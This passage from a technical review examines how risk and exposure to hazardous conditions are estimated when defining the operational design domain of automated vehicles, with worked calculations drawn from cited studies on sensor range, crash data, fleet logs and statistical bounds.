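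#### Long routes and short segments

A route's risk is the sum of its segments' risks, so longer routes have higher estimated risks. If the city route is 4 km long, a 30 km route on identical streets would have a risk of $0.60 in dry weather and fail the test. A passenger could make the same journey as two 15 km trips at $0.30 each, and both would pass. Lee and colleagues state that any route between two points in the finished ODD will be below the threshold, but a vehicle could exceed it by taking a long enough detour through permitted segments.

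Dividing the risk by distance solves this problem, but one dangerous junction may then barely raise the average for a long and otherwise quiet route. A limit for each segment would exclude the junction, but the result would depend on where the analysts divided the road. They could get a dangerous stretch accepted by dividing it into enough pieces, much as analysts can lower an exposure grade in HARA by splitting a situation.

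In Austria's procedure for test drives, described in AustriaTech's *Route Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2025), a road-safety expert divides a route wherever its character changes significantly and rates each section from 1 to 5 on criteria such as lighting, markings and visibility at junctions. The section's overall rating is its worst (highest) rating on any criterion instead of a sum. A minor road with a speed limit of 30 km/h or less and fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day scores 1 on the speed and traffic criterion, while one with a limit above 50 km/h and more than 5,000 vehicles a day scores 5. Traffic volume is a rough measure of exposure here.

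If a section scores 3 or more, the expert has to identify remedies, first in the infrastructure and then in the vehicle or its operation. The options include driving more slowly and not using automated driving on that section. Scoring each section by its worst rating makes it harder for better ratings to hide a dangerous junction, but a section with one criterion at 4 gets the same result as a section with ten. The ratings mostly describe the road, so they can't replace measurements of how a particular ADS performs on it.

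#### Too few failures to count

The likelihood of failure is usually the hardest of the three factors to establish. In the example, the ADS fails once in 10 million dry encounters. By a standard rule, engineers who observe no failures in *n* independent encounters can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show with that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, they would need about 30 million encounters without a failure, or 75 million trips at 0.4 encounters per trip.

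With a smaller sample, the observed failure rate and its upper limit may lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the developer has tested 1 million encounters in heavy rain and seen no failures. The observed rate is zero, so the estimated risk is zero and the city route passes. The upper limit is 3 failures per million encounters, which gives a risk of $2.40, and the route fails. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation needs a very large amount of data, but they don't specify which of the two risk estimates to compare with the threshold. They propose adding simulated and altered data, which helps only if the artificial rain affects the sensors as real rain would. An error in the simulation would affect all the extra encounters, so running more wouldn't correct it.

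#### One number or two

A single expected-loss figure can be the same for a rare fatal crash and a series of minor scrapes. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI models that turn images into driving actions and text, proposes two figures for each driving scenario. The first is how much disturbance the model tolerates before the error in its path exceeds a 15% limit. The second is how often the consequences are severe when its text output changes. Responding to a stop signal and passing another vehicle had the same tolerance, but severe consequences were more common with the stop signal. The paper therefore recommends different responses to the two scenarios, which a developer looking only at tolerance would treat alike.

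Lee's formula would also distinguish these two scenarios, because it multiplies by severity. But the result wouldn't show why they differ, which a developer needs to know to choose a remedy. Two figures still aren't enough to calculate total risk, because neither includes how often the vehicle meets a stop signal.

### Excluding what the sensors cannot do

A developer can reject some conditions without knowing how common they are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (2024), Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri start with the regulations, safety requirements and traffic rules that apply to a function. They use these to work out what the vehicle must be able to do, and then what its sensors must detect. They compare this with what the sensors can detect in each condition. If the sensors fall short, the developer must improve them or exclude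 the condition.

Their example is an automated lane-keeping system. UN Regulation 157 permits such systems at up to 130 km/h, and Eichenseer and colleagues take from it a minimum forward detection range of 150 m at that speed. They measured the range of two sensor arrangements in CARLA, a driving simulator:

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

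At night, the camera's range alone falls 15 m short of the required minimum. The developer could add lidar or exclude night driving, and Eichenseer and colleagues exclude it in their example. A lower speed limit at night might also have been enough, because the regulation sets different minimum ranges for different speeds. Their simulated night had no light source, so the figures illustrate the procedure but don't establish the camera's range on a real car with headlights.

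Exposure plays no part in this decision, so night driving fails the test whether it makes up 1% or 50% of the vehicle's operating time. Engineers also don't need to count very rare failures, because they can measure detection range directly.

However, this procedure works only where there is a minimum requirement that engineers can test. Meeting the requirement doesn't make night driving safe, because a sensor that can detect objects at 193 m may still misclassify a pedestrian at 50 m. Eichenseer and colleagues present the procedure as a way to narrow the range of conditions that need testing, and a developer could use it before calculating risk for the rest. In the earlier example, the developer would exclude the motorway if heavy rain cut detection below the required range, even though its estimated risk was $0.002.

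### Looking for dangerous combinations

Some hazards arise only when several conditions coincide. *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding these hazards and estimating their probability. The team applied it to a conceptual system that drives at up to 130 km/h on German motorways. The system's initial ODD excluded roadworks, extreme weather, and entering or leaving the motorway.

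Analysts apply keywords such as "too late" or "too few" to each manoeuvre to imagine how it could go wrong. They then trace the error back through the system to environmental conditions that could trigger it. In one scenario they found, fog weakens the lidar and poor light in a tunnel weakens the cameras. A much slower car then moves into the vehicle's path from the left, where the front radar can't detect it. Lee's method could evaluate cars on a tunnel segment in fog, but a single failure rate for all cars would mix this dangerous case with many easier ones.

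For each combination of conditions, Kramer and colleagues multiply the exposure to each condition by the probability that it causes an error. They add the results for all the combinations that could cause the hazard, then multiply by the probability of the basic driving scenario:

Probability of hazard ≤ P(scenario) × Σ Π (exposure × error rate)

Here Π is the product of the terms for all the conditions in one combination. If an error rate is unknown, the analysts set it to 1, which assumes that the condition always causes the error.

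Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the probability per hour of driving is 0.1 for a slow car cutting in, 0.01 for fog and 0.02 for a dark tunnel. With both error rates set to 1, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per hour.

Kramer and colleagues suggest four probability classes, and this estimate is in the second highest, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per hour. If tests show that fog and darkness each cause an error only 1% of the time, the estimate drops by a factor of 10,000, to 2 in a billion per hour, which is in the lowest class (up to 1 in 10 million). The analysts combine the class with the severity of the possible harm to decide whether the hazard needs further measures and how effective those must be. They leave out controllability because the passengers have very little control over the driving.

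When the risk is too high, developers can first look for better data to replace their pessimistic assumptions. If that isn't enough, they can add technical safeguards such as redundant sensors, restrict the ODD, make the vehicle drive more cautiously, or seek changes outside the vehicle, such as better infrastructure. They may then have to repeat the whole analysis. Lee's procedure instead restricts the ODD automatically, removing whatever exceeds the threshold.

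Analysts can also reverse the calculation to set a target for the sensors. To get the fog and tunnel hazard into the lowest class, the two error rates multiplied together must be no more than

0.0000001 ÷ 0.00002 = 0.005.

An error rate of 7% for each sensor would just meet this target.

All these results depend on the conditions being independent. If the tunnels are in mountain valleys where fog often collects, fog and tunnels will coincide more often than the product of their separate probabilities implies. The true probability could then exceed the supposed upper limit. Kramer and colleagues include a search for common causes, but the formula has no term for the link between fog and tunnels. An analyst would have to replace the two exposures with a measured frequency of fog at tunnels.

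*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) handles the large number of combinations of conditions in two stages. The initial hazard assessment covers only the conditions that affect the consequences of a dangerous action, such as collision speed, and leaves out those that could provoke the action, which greatly reduces the number of scenarios. Engineers use the joint distribution of all the conditions later, when they evaluate the remaining risk of the finished design. The first stage would therefore leave out low sun that blinds a camera but doesn't make the crash worse, so a developer couldn't use that stage alone to decide whether to allow low sun.

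*Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, 2023) presents a later approach that divides up the wider operational domain itself. Analysts identify factors associated with increased risk in traffic, study how these factors cause it, and use the results to derive both the ODD and the behaviour the system should show.

### Modelling the sequence of driving

The methods so far evaluate routes or scenarios one at a time. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, instead model driving as a random sequence of states. At any moment the vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, moving fast or slowly, and braking or not braking, which gives eight states. "Fast" means above 15 m/s (54 km/h), and they count any accident at those speeds as serious. Braking means that a hazard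 is present.

Popov and colleagues used recordings of human driving on multi-lane roads to estimate how the vehicle moves between states. When a hazard appears, the ADS may detect it in time, detect it late or fail to respond properly. The model gives the probability of at least one accident during 9,100 hours of driving, slightly more than a year without a break.

In one experiment, perception overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000, and planning was perfect as long as perception noticed the hazard at once. The probability of a serious accident was about 0.1%, and the probability of a minor one was 0.12%. When perception overlooked only 1 hazard in 10,000, both probabilities fell about tenfold. At high speed, the same rate of perception failure did more harm between intersections than at them, while at low speed it did more harm at intersections.

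Popov and colleagues recommend improving perception first for fast driving between intersections, then at intersections. A developer choosing an ODD could use the same ranking to look for conditions to exclude. But the ranking combines the danger of a driving state with how often hazards arise in it, so ordinary driving may rank high simply because there is so much of it, and excluding the highest-ranked state could remove most of the service.

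Planning failures produced higher figures. With perfect perception and a planning failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one accident over the 9,100 hours exceeded 3%. This doesn't establish that planning matters more than perception in real vehicles, because the researchers chose both failure rates, and one is a probability per hazard while the other is a rate over time. No suitable data existed for some of the values, so Popov and colleagues tried a range of them to see which affected the result most.

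The model's estimates of how often hazards arise can also be inaccurate. The recordings contain 3,111 transitions out of fast driving without braking at an intersection, and only 2 of them (0.06%) are to fast braking at the intersection. Popov and colleagues calculated a rate for each type of transition, and acknowledge that they initially ignored how much more common some types are than others. If the seven published rates are treated as competing, as the paper describes, fast braking follows in about 25% of cases, nearly 400 times the observed share. The model shows how a developer could include changing conditions in a risk estimate, but its figures for intersections are too unreliable to decide whether an ODD should include intersections.

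Popov and colleagues see such models as mainly useful early in development, when engineers have to divide the permitted failures among subsystems or predict safety in a different country. Once a fleet has driven far enough for its accident rate to be measured directly, they expect the model to give a less certain estimate than counting the accidents in the same data.

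## How is exposure to hazardous conditions measured?

To calculate the risk of driving in heavy rain, a developer needs to know how often the vehicle would encounter it. This frequency also helps engineers decide which failures to fix first. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) gives two examples. Failing to detect the vehicle ahead is a priority because the situation is so common, while failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing might be accepted as a residual risk. Heavy rain, roadworks and standing water fall between these extremes, so developers need data on how often they occur.

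Analysts first have to distinguish exposure from occurrence, two quantities involved in ISO 21448 that are easy to confuse. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate definitions. Exposure is being in a scenario where a hazard can lead to harm. Occurrence is the probability of encountering a triggering condition, which is whatever provokes the system's error. In one of the paper's examples, the triggering condition is a sheet of ice falling from a lorry ahead, and the ADS has no adequate evasive manoeuvre. Exposure would depend on how often another car is alongside, where a swerve could hit it. Heavy rain can both provoke an error and worsen its outcome, so an analyst who multiplied by the frequency of rain once for each effect would count it twice and underestimate the risk.

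### Units and conversions

Analysts can express exposure as a frequency, a share of time or a share of distance, according to the review in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Converting between these units requires the vehicle's speed, the length of a trip or the duration of an encounter. For example, *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) reports 4.71 cut-ins per hour, where a cut-in is another vehicle moving into the lane just ahead. The table converts this rate, assuming an average speed of 50 km/h, a 20-minute trip and 5 seconds per cut-in.

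| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour | Measured | 4.71 |
| Per kilometre | 4.71 ÷ 50 | 0.094 |
| Per trip | 4.71 × 20 ÷ 60 | 1.57 |
| Share of time | 4.71 × 5 ÷ 3,600 | 0.65% |

An analyst can't convert a share of time into a number of encounters without knowing how long the encounters last. A fleet that spends 0.2% of its time in standing water spends 20 of every 10,000 hours there. Those 20 hours could be 7,200 puddles of 10 seconds each or a handful of long drives through flooded districts, and the two would test an ADS very differently.

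Shares of time and distance differ whenever the vehicle drives unusually fast or slowly in the condition:

Share of distance = share of time × speed in the condition ÷ average speed

*Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned trip across Germany on which motorways made up almost 98% of the distance but only about 93% of the time. These figures imply an average speed of roughly 106 km/h overall and 30 km/h off the motorway. The formula gives 7% × 30 ÷ 106 ≈ 2%, which matches the share of distance off the motorway. A developer who quoted local streets as 2% of the trip would understate the time spent among pedestrians and cyclists by a factor of more than three.

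### What each source of data can show

Only expert judgement can cover a hazard that nobody has recorded yet. Experts also choose which conditions to look for in the data. Their estimates of frequency are less reliable. Khastgir and colleagues ran a workshop in which groups of practitioners gave different exposure grades to the same event. De Gelder and Elrofai's team cite this subjectivity as a reason to count events in driving data instead, although somebody still has to define the events.

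#### Recordings of ordinary driving

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit sensors to people's cars and record their everyday trips. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest such study, SHRP 2, in which more than 3,500 people drove about 34 million miles at six US locations between 2010 and 2013. The SHRP 2 researchers recorded each trip from when the driver switched the car on until they switched it off, so the data include uneventful driving as well as crashes. Analysts can therefore count events and measure the total driving in which they occurred.

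Events such as turns are harder to find. Ali and colleagues looked for turns at junctions by combining the car's rate of rotation, its GPS heading and a digital map, and analysed more than 2.1 million of them. That is only about one turn every 16 miles, which seems low for commuting. The search may have missed some turns, so the data are better evidence of how people turn than of how often.

Even 34 million miles of driving include few of the worst outcomes. SHRP 2 recorded about 2,000 crashes, many of them minor, and the most serious were severe but not fatal. The recordings are also of human drivers, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that an ADS may drive differently and meet different situations.

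#### Crash databases

Crash databases cover the severe events that driving studies lack. Ali and colleagues use a US census of fatal crashes, which covers about 32,000 a year, and a sample of about 51,000 police-reported crashes drawn from roughly 6.1 million a year. Police reports describe the weather, the road and the vehicles' manoeuvres but don't contain a continuous record of speeds and paths.

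These databases also leave out trips without a crash, so the share of crashes that happen in a condition doesn't measure exposure to it. Suppose 10% of crashes happen in rain and 5% of driving time is in rain. Crashes per hour are then about twice as frequent in rain as on average. An analyst who used the 10% as exposure and multiplied it by a higher failure rate for rain would count part of the danger twice. The share also depends on the database. Turns at junctions account for 13.3% of the vehicles in fatal crashes, 27.3% of those in non-fatal police-reported crashes and 19.4% of the crashes in SHRP 2.

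To calculate a crash rate, analysts need a total mileage from another source. Ali and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the number of registered vehicles of each age by the average annual mileage for that age and adding the results. They do this because official mileage totals can't be restricted to the cars in their study. Their formula has no term for weather, so it can't supply the 5% in the rain example. *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* uses German crash cases to quantify the risk associated with particular factors in a chosen operational domain. Such work helps identify conditions that deserve attention, but a developer still needs to find out how common they are in ordinary traffic.

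#### Weather and road records

Maps and weather records cover places where no test vehicle has been. A map can show how many kilometres of road run through tunnels or have a single lane, and weather records can show how many hours of rain a city gets. To turn these figures into exposure, the analyst has to weight them by when and where the vehicles drive.

For example, suppose it rains during 4% of daytime hours and 10% of night-time hours, and that day and night are equally long. Rain then fills 7% of the calendar. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving by day would encounter rain for

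0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%

of its driving time. Road length needs the same correction. Kaiser and colleagues point out that a country may have many kilometres of road that hardly anyone uses, so the share of the network with some feature can differ greatly from the share of driving on it. A station's rainfall record also doesn't show whether the water drained away or collected under a particular railway bridge.

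#### Fleet logs

Logs from an automated fleet most closely match the exposure a developer wants to measure, because they come from the actual vehicles on their actual routes. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scheme for Singapore in which developers upload driving data almost immediately after deployment begins, and analysts anonymise the data and use them to extend the scenario database for later assessments. Ploeg and colleagues would prefer to use data from automated vehicles from the start, but accept that few such vehicles exist early on.

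Developers can also use logs to find conditions they failed to anticipate. *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020) recommends tracking how often conditions force a vehicle out of its ODD, how complete the ODD description is, and how thoroughly the developer has validated it. Frequent exits would suggest that an excluded condition is more common on the routes than the developer assumed. To compare logs from several companies, analysts need a shared definition of each condition, and ASAM intends its OpenODD format to make exposure to particular ODD attributes measurable.

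### From driving data to a risk estimate

The 2021 study by de Gelder and colleagues combines measured exposure with simulated crashes to estimate injuries per hour. They tested a model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead while a person supervises. Adaptive cruise control isn't an ADS, but the method would work for one.

Their data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove one instrumented car six times around a 50 km route of urban roads, rural roads and highways. Three radars and a camera tracked the surrounding traffic for 63 hours. The researchers attached tags such as "braking" or "changing lane" to each nearby vehicle, then searched for combinations of tags that defined three scenario categories:

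- The vehicle ahead brakes: 1,300 cases, or 20.6 per hour
- Another vehicle cuts in: 297 cases, or 4.71 per hour
- The car approaches a slower vehicle: 291 cases, or 4.62 per hour

#### Simulating the outcomes

A 63-hour recording contains far too few crashes to count, so the researchers simulated them. They described each case by two or three numbers, such as the gap and both vehicles' speeds in a cut-in. They estimated how these numbers vary together by placing a small bell-shaped curve around each recorded case and adding the curves. This let them generate new cases similar to the recorded ones.

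They first ran 10,000 simulations for each category. Most cases were harmless, so they took the 200 most critical ones, judged by how close in time the vehicles came to a collision, and generated more cases like them. This technique, called importance sampling, exaggerates the danger unless corrected. They therefore weighted each result by how likely the case is in real driving, so that a case the simulation produced 100 times too often counts for one hundredth as much.

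For each simulated collision, a statistical model built on 1,406 real rear-end crashes gave the probability of at least a moderate injury. The risk for a category is then

Risk per hour = exposure × severity × controllability

Severity here is the average probability of such an injury per encounter if no driver intervenes, so it includes the chance of a collision, unlike the S grade in ISO 26262. Controllability is the fraction of that probability that remains when a driver is ready to brake, so a value of 1 means the driver can't reduce it. ISO 26262 adds grades, while this formula multiplies its terms, but the two methods are consistent if one grade corresponds to a factor of about ten, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying.

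#### The results

With a supervising driver, the estimated risk was 5.72 injuries per million hours for braking by the vehicle ahead, 17.5 per million hours for cut-ins, and less than one per billion hours for approaching a slower vehicle. The table gives these rates as the average time between injuries. Its last column leaves out the driver's effect by multiplying only exposure and severity.

| Scenario category | Exposure per hour | Hours per injury, with driver | Hours per injury, no driver |
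|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 175,000 | 4,300 |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 57,000 | About 57,000 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 1.3 billion | 10,000 |

Cut-ins are the most dangerous of the three categories when a driver supervises the vehicle and the least dangerous when nobody does. The driver hardly ever prevents an injury after a cut-in but almost always does when approaching a slower vehicle. With a driver, the probability of injury per encounter varies by a factor of more than 20,000 among the categories, while exposure varies by a factor of less than five. Without one, the probability of injury varies only about sixfold, so exposure is about as important as severity in ranking these scenarios.

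The researchers also simulated two triggering conditions. Limiting the car's braking to 3 m/s², as a slippery road might, raised the risk about fiftyfold when the vehicle ahead braked but left the risk from cut-ins at the same order of magnitude. Reducing the driver's view to 60 m greatly increased the risk of approaching a slower vehicle but had no effect in the other two categories, because the vehicle ahead was already within 60 m whenever the driver needed to see it. The simulated radar's range was unchanged, so this result applies only to a supervised car.

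These figures are for driving in which the condition is always present, and the researchers didn't estimate how often that is. If slippery roads filled 1% of driving and vehicles ahead braked equally often on them, the average risk in that category would be

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49

times the risk on good roads. A condition that fills 1% of driving would then account for about a third of the total risk.

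#### How far the figures can be trusted

Putze and colleagues object that the study omits the probability of the triggering conditions, and they consider its treatment of controllability and the validity of its simulations debatable. De Gelder and Elrofai's team acknowledges much of this. The simulation was a simple proof of concept, and in the scenario of approaching a slower vehicle, the statistical uncertainty was nearly as large as the estimate.

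The exposure figures come from one route in daytime and good weather. If the events occurred independently at a constant average rate, they would follow a Poisson distribution, but the researchers tested this and found that they did not (p < 0.001). They suggest that the rate varies with the road, the driver and the time of day. For instance, cut-ins are less likely on a rural road than on a highway, so an average of 4.71 per hour may not describe either kind of road well.

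The distance is also hard to reconcile with the 63 hours. Twenty drivers each driving 50 km six times would cover 6,000 km, the total the 2025 review gives for this data set. Driving that far in 63 hours would require an average speed of 95 km/h, which is high for a route that includes urban roads. If the 297 cut-ins were counted in 63 hours that cover only part of the driving, dividing them by 6,000 km would give too low a rate per kilometre.

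Three scenario categories also can't represent a whole ODD. The researchers mention an existing list of 67 categories as a starting point and expect a complex ODD to need more. Adding the risks of all the categories gives an upper limit on the total risk, because an event that belongs to two categories is counted twice. This limit holds only if no category is missing.

### Separating a scenario from its variations

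A cut-in at 50 m is routine, but one at 5 m may make a collision unavoidable. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, account for this difference with two separate probabilities. They developed their scheme for MUSICC, a scenario database intended for the approval of automated vehicles.

A functional scenario in MUSICC is a description in words, such as "another vehicle cuts in". Its exposure, *e*, is how often it happens per hour or the share of driving it makes up. A concrete scenario has a fixed value for every variable, including the gap and the speeds. Its conditional probability, *p(x)*, is how likely those values are given that a cut-in happens. For a continuous variable such as the gap, the probability of any exact value is zero, so analysts work with ranges or densities.

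If a vehicle meets standing water twice in 1,000 hours, and the water is more than 15 cm deep in 5% of those encounters, multiplying the two figures gives one encounter with deep water in 10,000 hours. A developer might have good data on depth from a few storms but poor data on how often storms occur, or the reverse. Estimating the two figures separately shows which one needs better data.

Myers and Saigol use exposure to convert a limit per hour into a limit per encounter. If the regulator tolerates at most λ outcomes of a given severity per hour from one functional scenario, the acceptable proportion of encounters that end that way is

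Acceptable proportion = λ ÷ *e*

Suppose λ is 1 in 100 million per hour. With 4.71 cut-ins per hour, the ADS is allowed to cause such an outcome in about 2 of every billion cut-ins. If standing water occurs once in 1,000 hours, the limit is 1 in every 100,000 encounters with it. An error in the exposure estimate changes the limit by the same factor. If standing water is actually ten times as common as estimated, the limit should be 1 in every million encounters.

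Testers then draw concrete scenarios according to *p(x)*, simulate them and compare the proportion of bad outcomes with the limit. They can run more tests for demanding functional scenarios than for easy ones, but the concrete scenarios within each must represent real traffic. De Gelder and Elrofai's weighting lets testers concentrate on dangerous concrete scenarios without breaking this rule.

Myers and Saigol's scheme depends on *e* and *p(x)*, which they assume someone else calculates and stores in the database. Because λ applies to each functional scenario separately, the total permitted risk grows with the number of scenarios on the list. A regulator who divided cut-ins into ten types, each with its own λ, would allow ten times as many serious outcomes from them.

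### Measuring the size of an ODD

Some measures describe how much an ODD contains without estimating how dangerous it is. In the simplest ones, Kaiser and colleagues treat the ODD as a set and count its members. A system that works on highways and country roads but not on city streets covers two of three road types, or 67%. If those two types make up 25% and 40% of a region's road length, the system covers 65% of the network. Analysts can also compare two ODDs by dividing the size of their overlap by the size of everything either includes, which gives 1 for identical ODDs and 0 for ODDs that don't overlap.

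For the trip across Germany, Kaiser and colleagues used OpenStreetMap to find where a motorway system could operate. They first assumed it could handle every part of the motorway, then excluded places where a lane ends and the car must merge.

| Measure | All motorway included | Lane endings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Distance inside the ODD | 1,206 km | 1,117 km |
| Time inside the ODD | 10.8 hours | 10.0 hours |
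| Times the driver must take over | 2 | 258 |
| Longest stretch without taking over | 5.7 hours | About 10 minutes |

The exclusion removes only 7% of the distance but makes the system almost useless to a driver who wanted to read. It also creates 256 additional handovers, each with its own hazards. The researchers calculated the times from speed limits, capped at 120 km/h, so congestion would change them.

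None of these measures estimates risk. An ODD could cover 98% of a trip while a few kilometres of roadworks contained most of the danger. But Kaiser and colleagues note that the statistics behind the measures, such as the share of driving on highways or the frequency of pedestrians on highways, can serve as exposure figures in a hazard analysis.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order. Instead of writing an ODD and then collecting data on it, they derive the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension for every variable, such as speed or visibility. The point gets a score that is highest at its own position and falls off with distance. The method combines the scores at any new condition as

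Combined score = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)…

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the scores from the individual points. Two neighbouring points that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 would produce 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using recordings they had held back, so that it would exclude no more than a chosen share of similar conditions in future. If users know that certain conditions lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby curves until those conditions score close to zero.

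They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which the true ODD was known. With a threshold that allowed the method to exclude 10% of valid recordings, more than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were in the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. It left out large regions of the known ODD for which there were no aircraft recordings.

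As Christensen and colleagues state, the derived ODD shows where data are dense and doesn't measure risk. A dangerous condition stays in it if vehicles have recorded the condition and nobody has marked it as excluded. The derived ODD doesn't measure exposure either, because the software merges repeated observations before drawing the boundary. A condition that vehicles met a thousand times counts the same as one they met once. A road developer could use the result to find gaps in a data set, but would need the visit counts, which the method records separately, to estimate how often each condition occurs.

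### When a condition never appears in the data

If a fleet drives for 10,000 hours without meeting a flooded road, the measured exposure is zero. The true rate could still be well above zero. If encounters occur independently at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(none) = e^(−*rT*)

If vehicles drive *T* hours without meeting a flooded road, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the encounter rate *r* at which the probability of meeting none would be 5%. Solving e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *rT* = 3.0, so the limit is 3 ÷ *T*, the same rule as for test encounters without a failure. For 10,000 hours, the limit is 3 in 10,000 hours, or one flooded road in about 3,300 hours. The data are therefore consistent with up to 300 flooded roads a year for a fleet that drives a million hours annually.

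Myers and Saigol use the same reasoning for test results. They take an acceptable rate of one serious outcome in 10 million tests and suppose that testers run exactly 10 million. Even a perfect record isn't enough, because a system right at the limit would have a 37% chance of achieving one. Two failures in 10 million don't prove that the system is unacceptable either. A system at the limit would fail at least twice in 26% of such test series. (Myers and Saigol give 18%, which is the probability of exactly two failures.)

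The flood calculation is optimistic because floods aren't independent. A storm that floods one underpass will probably flood others, and every vehicle in the city may meet them on the same evening. A hundred cars could complete 10,000 hours in about ten dry days. Counting storms rather than hours makes more sense. If the test period included five heavy storms and none flooded a route, the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 45% chance of flooding in each storm, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

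Estimates are also uncertain when events do appear. If cut-ins followed a Poisson distribution, 297 of them in 63 hours would put the true rate between about 4.2 and 5.3 per hour. Since they don't, the real uncertainty is probably larger. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues finds that researchers on automated driving have seldom discussed the uncertainty of exposure estimates. One method it describes for measuring this uncertainty is bootstrapping, in which analysts repeatedly draw random samples from their data and see how much the estimate changes. For this data set, it would be sensible to draw all the data from a lap or a driver at once, so that related events stay together.

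### When conditions occur together

Developers often know how common two conditions are separately but not how often they coincide. Suppose rain fills 5% of driving and standing water fills 0.2%. If the two were independent, both would be present for

5% × 0.2% = 0.01%

of driving, or 1 hour in 10,000. But standing water comes mostly from rain. If it occurred only while rain was falling, the two would coincide for the full 0.2%, or 20 hours in 10,000. The assumption of independence would make the combination look twenty times rarer than it is.

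The correct calculation multiplies the share of one condition by the share of the other within it. In this example, rain is present for 5% of driving and standing water for 4% of rainy driving, so both are present for 5% × 4% = 0.2% of driving. In practice, some water remains after the rain stops, so the true figure would lie between the two results. An analyst without joint data can use the smaller of the two separate shares as an upper limit, because two conditions can't coincide for longer than the rarer one lasts.

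Dependence can also make a combination rarer. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of a region where 30% of driving is on highways and 20% is at night. If the two were independent, 6% of driving would be on highways at night, but if many people avoid highways after dark, the true figure might be 3%. Using 6% would overstate the exposure and could lead a developer to exclude an acceptable combination.

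Measuring every combination of conditions directly is impractical because each additional variable divides the data into smaller groups, until most are empty. According to the 2025 review, the more flexible statistical methods work poorly with many variables, so researchers commonly assume that the variables are independent. A developer can reduce the error from this assumption by jointly measuring conditions with an obvious common cause, such as rain, standing water, spray and poor visibility, and treating only unrelated conditions as independent.

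### What is missing from the logs

More driving reduces the statistical uncertainty in a fleet's logs, but it doesn't correct for hours when the vehicles stayed in the depot. Suppose heavy rain falls during 2% of a robotaxi fleet's planned operating hours, and the company cancels 90% of the driving in it. For every 100 planned hours, the logs contain 98 hours without heavy rain and 0.2 hours with it. Heavy rain then appears to fill

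0.2 ÷ 98.2 ≈ 0.2%

of driving, a tenth of its true share of the planned service. If the company later used this figure to argue that heavy rain is too rare to matter, its own cancellations would have produced the evidence.

The remaining 0.2 hours are probably not typical either, because dispatchers are more likely to keep vehicles on the road when the rain is easing or the streets drain well. The logs would then understate both the exposure to heavy rain and, in Myers and Saigol's terms, the probability of its worst versions. An ODD derived from such logs by Christensen's method would leave out the conditions the vehicles had avoided, even if the ADS could handle them.

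Selective storage causes a different bias. If a vehicle saves data only around hard braking or a sensor fault, dangerous moments will seem more common than they are, and the analyst can't correct this without a record of the uneventful hours.

To correct the rain figure, the company can log every cancelled hour and its reason, then combine the planned schedule with local weather records. That would restore the 2%, but it wouldn't show which streets were flooded during the cancelled hours, because none of the fleet's vehicles were driving then. For that, the company would need other sources, such as roadside sensors, road closure records or a survey car with a human driver.

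## What if the vehicle's own driving changes its exposure?

A robotaxi company that cancels trips in heavy rain reduces its vehicles' exposure to it. The driving software also affects exposure during every trip. An ADS that keeps a long gap to the vehicle ahead will rarely need to brake hard, and one that mainly uses motorways will meet few pedestrians. Exposure therefore depends partly on the design, although analysts using HARA treat it as a fact they can establish beforehand.

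Warg and colleagues argue that the ISO 26262 procedure therefore doesn't suit an ADS. They propose first setting limits on how often crashes and injuries may happen, and studying exposure later, when engineers have to show that the vehicle stays within those limits.

### Four objections to the standard analysis

One objection is that an ADS may meet a practically infinite number of situations unless its ODD is very limited. The safety goals from a HARA have to be complete, meaning that a vehicle that meets all of them is functionally safe. Analysts can manage this for a brake or an airbag, because a driver expects only a few things of it, but an ADS has to drive safely from one place to another. Warg and colleagues accept that the older method may work for a vehicle as simple as Stolte's unmanned roadworks vehicle.

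They also object to treating exposure as an input. For an ordinary car, analysts can take exposure from statistics on how people drive, because the function under analysis doesn't affect those statistics. A new airbag controller, for example, doesn't change how often people drive at night. But the situations an ADS encounters depend on its earlier decisions, and avoiding dangerous situations is an important part of how it stays safe.

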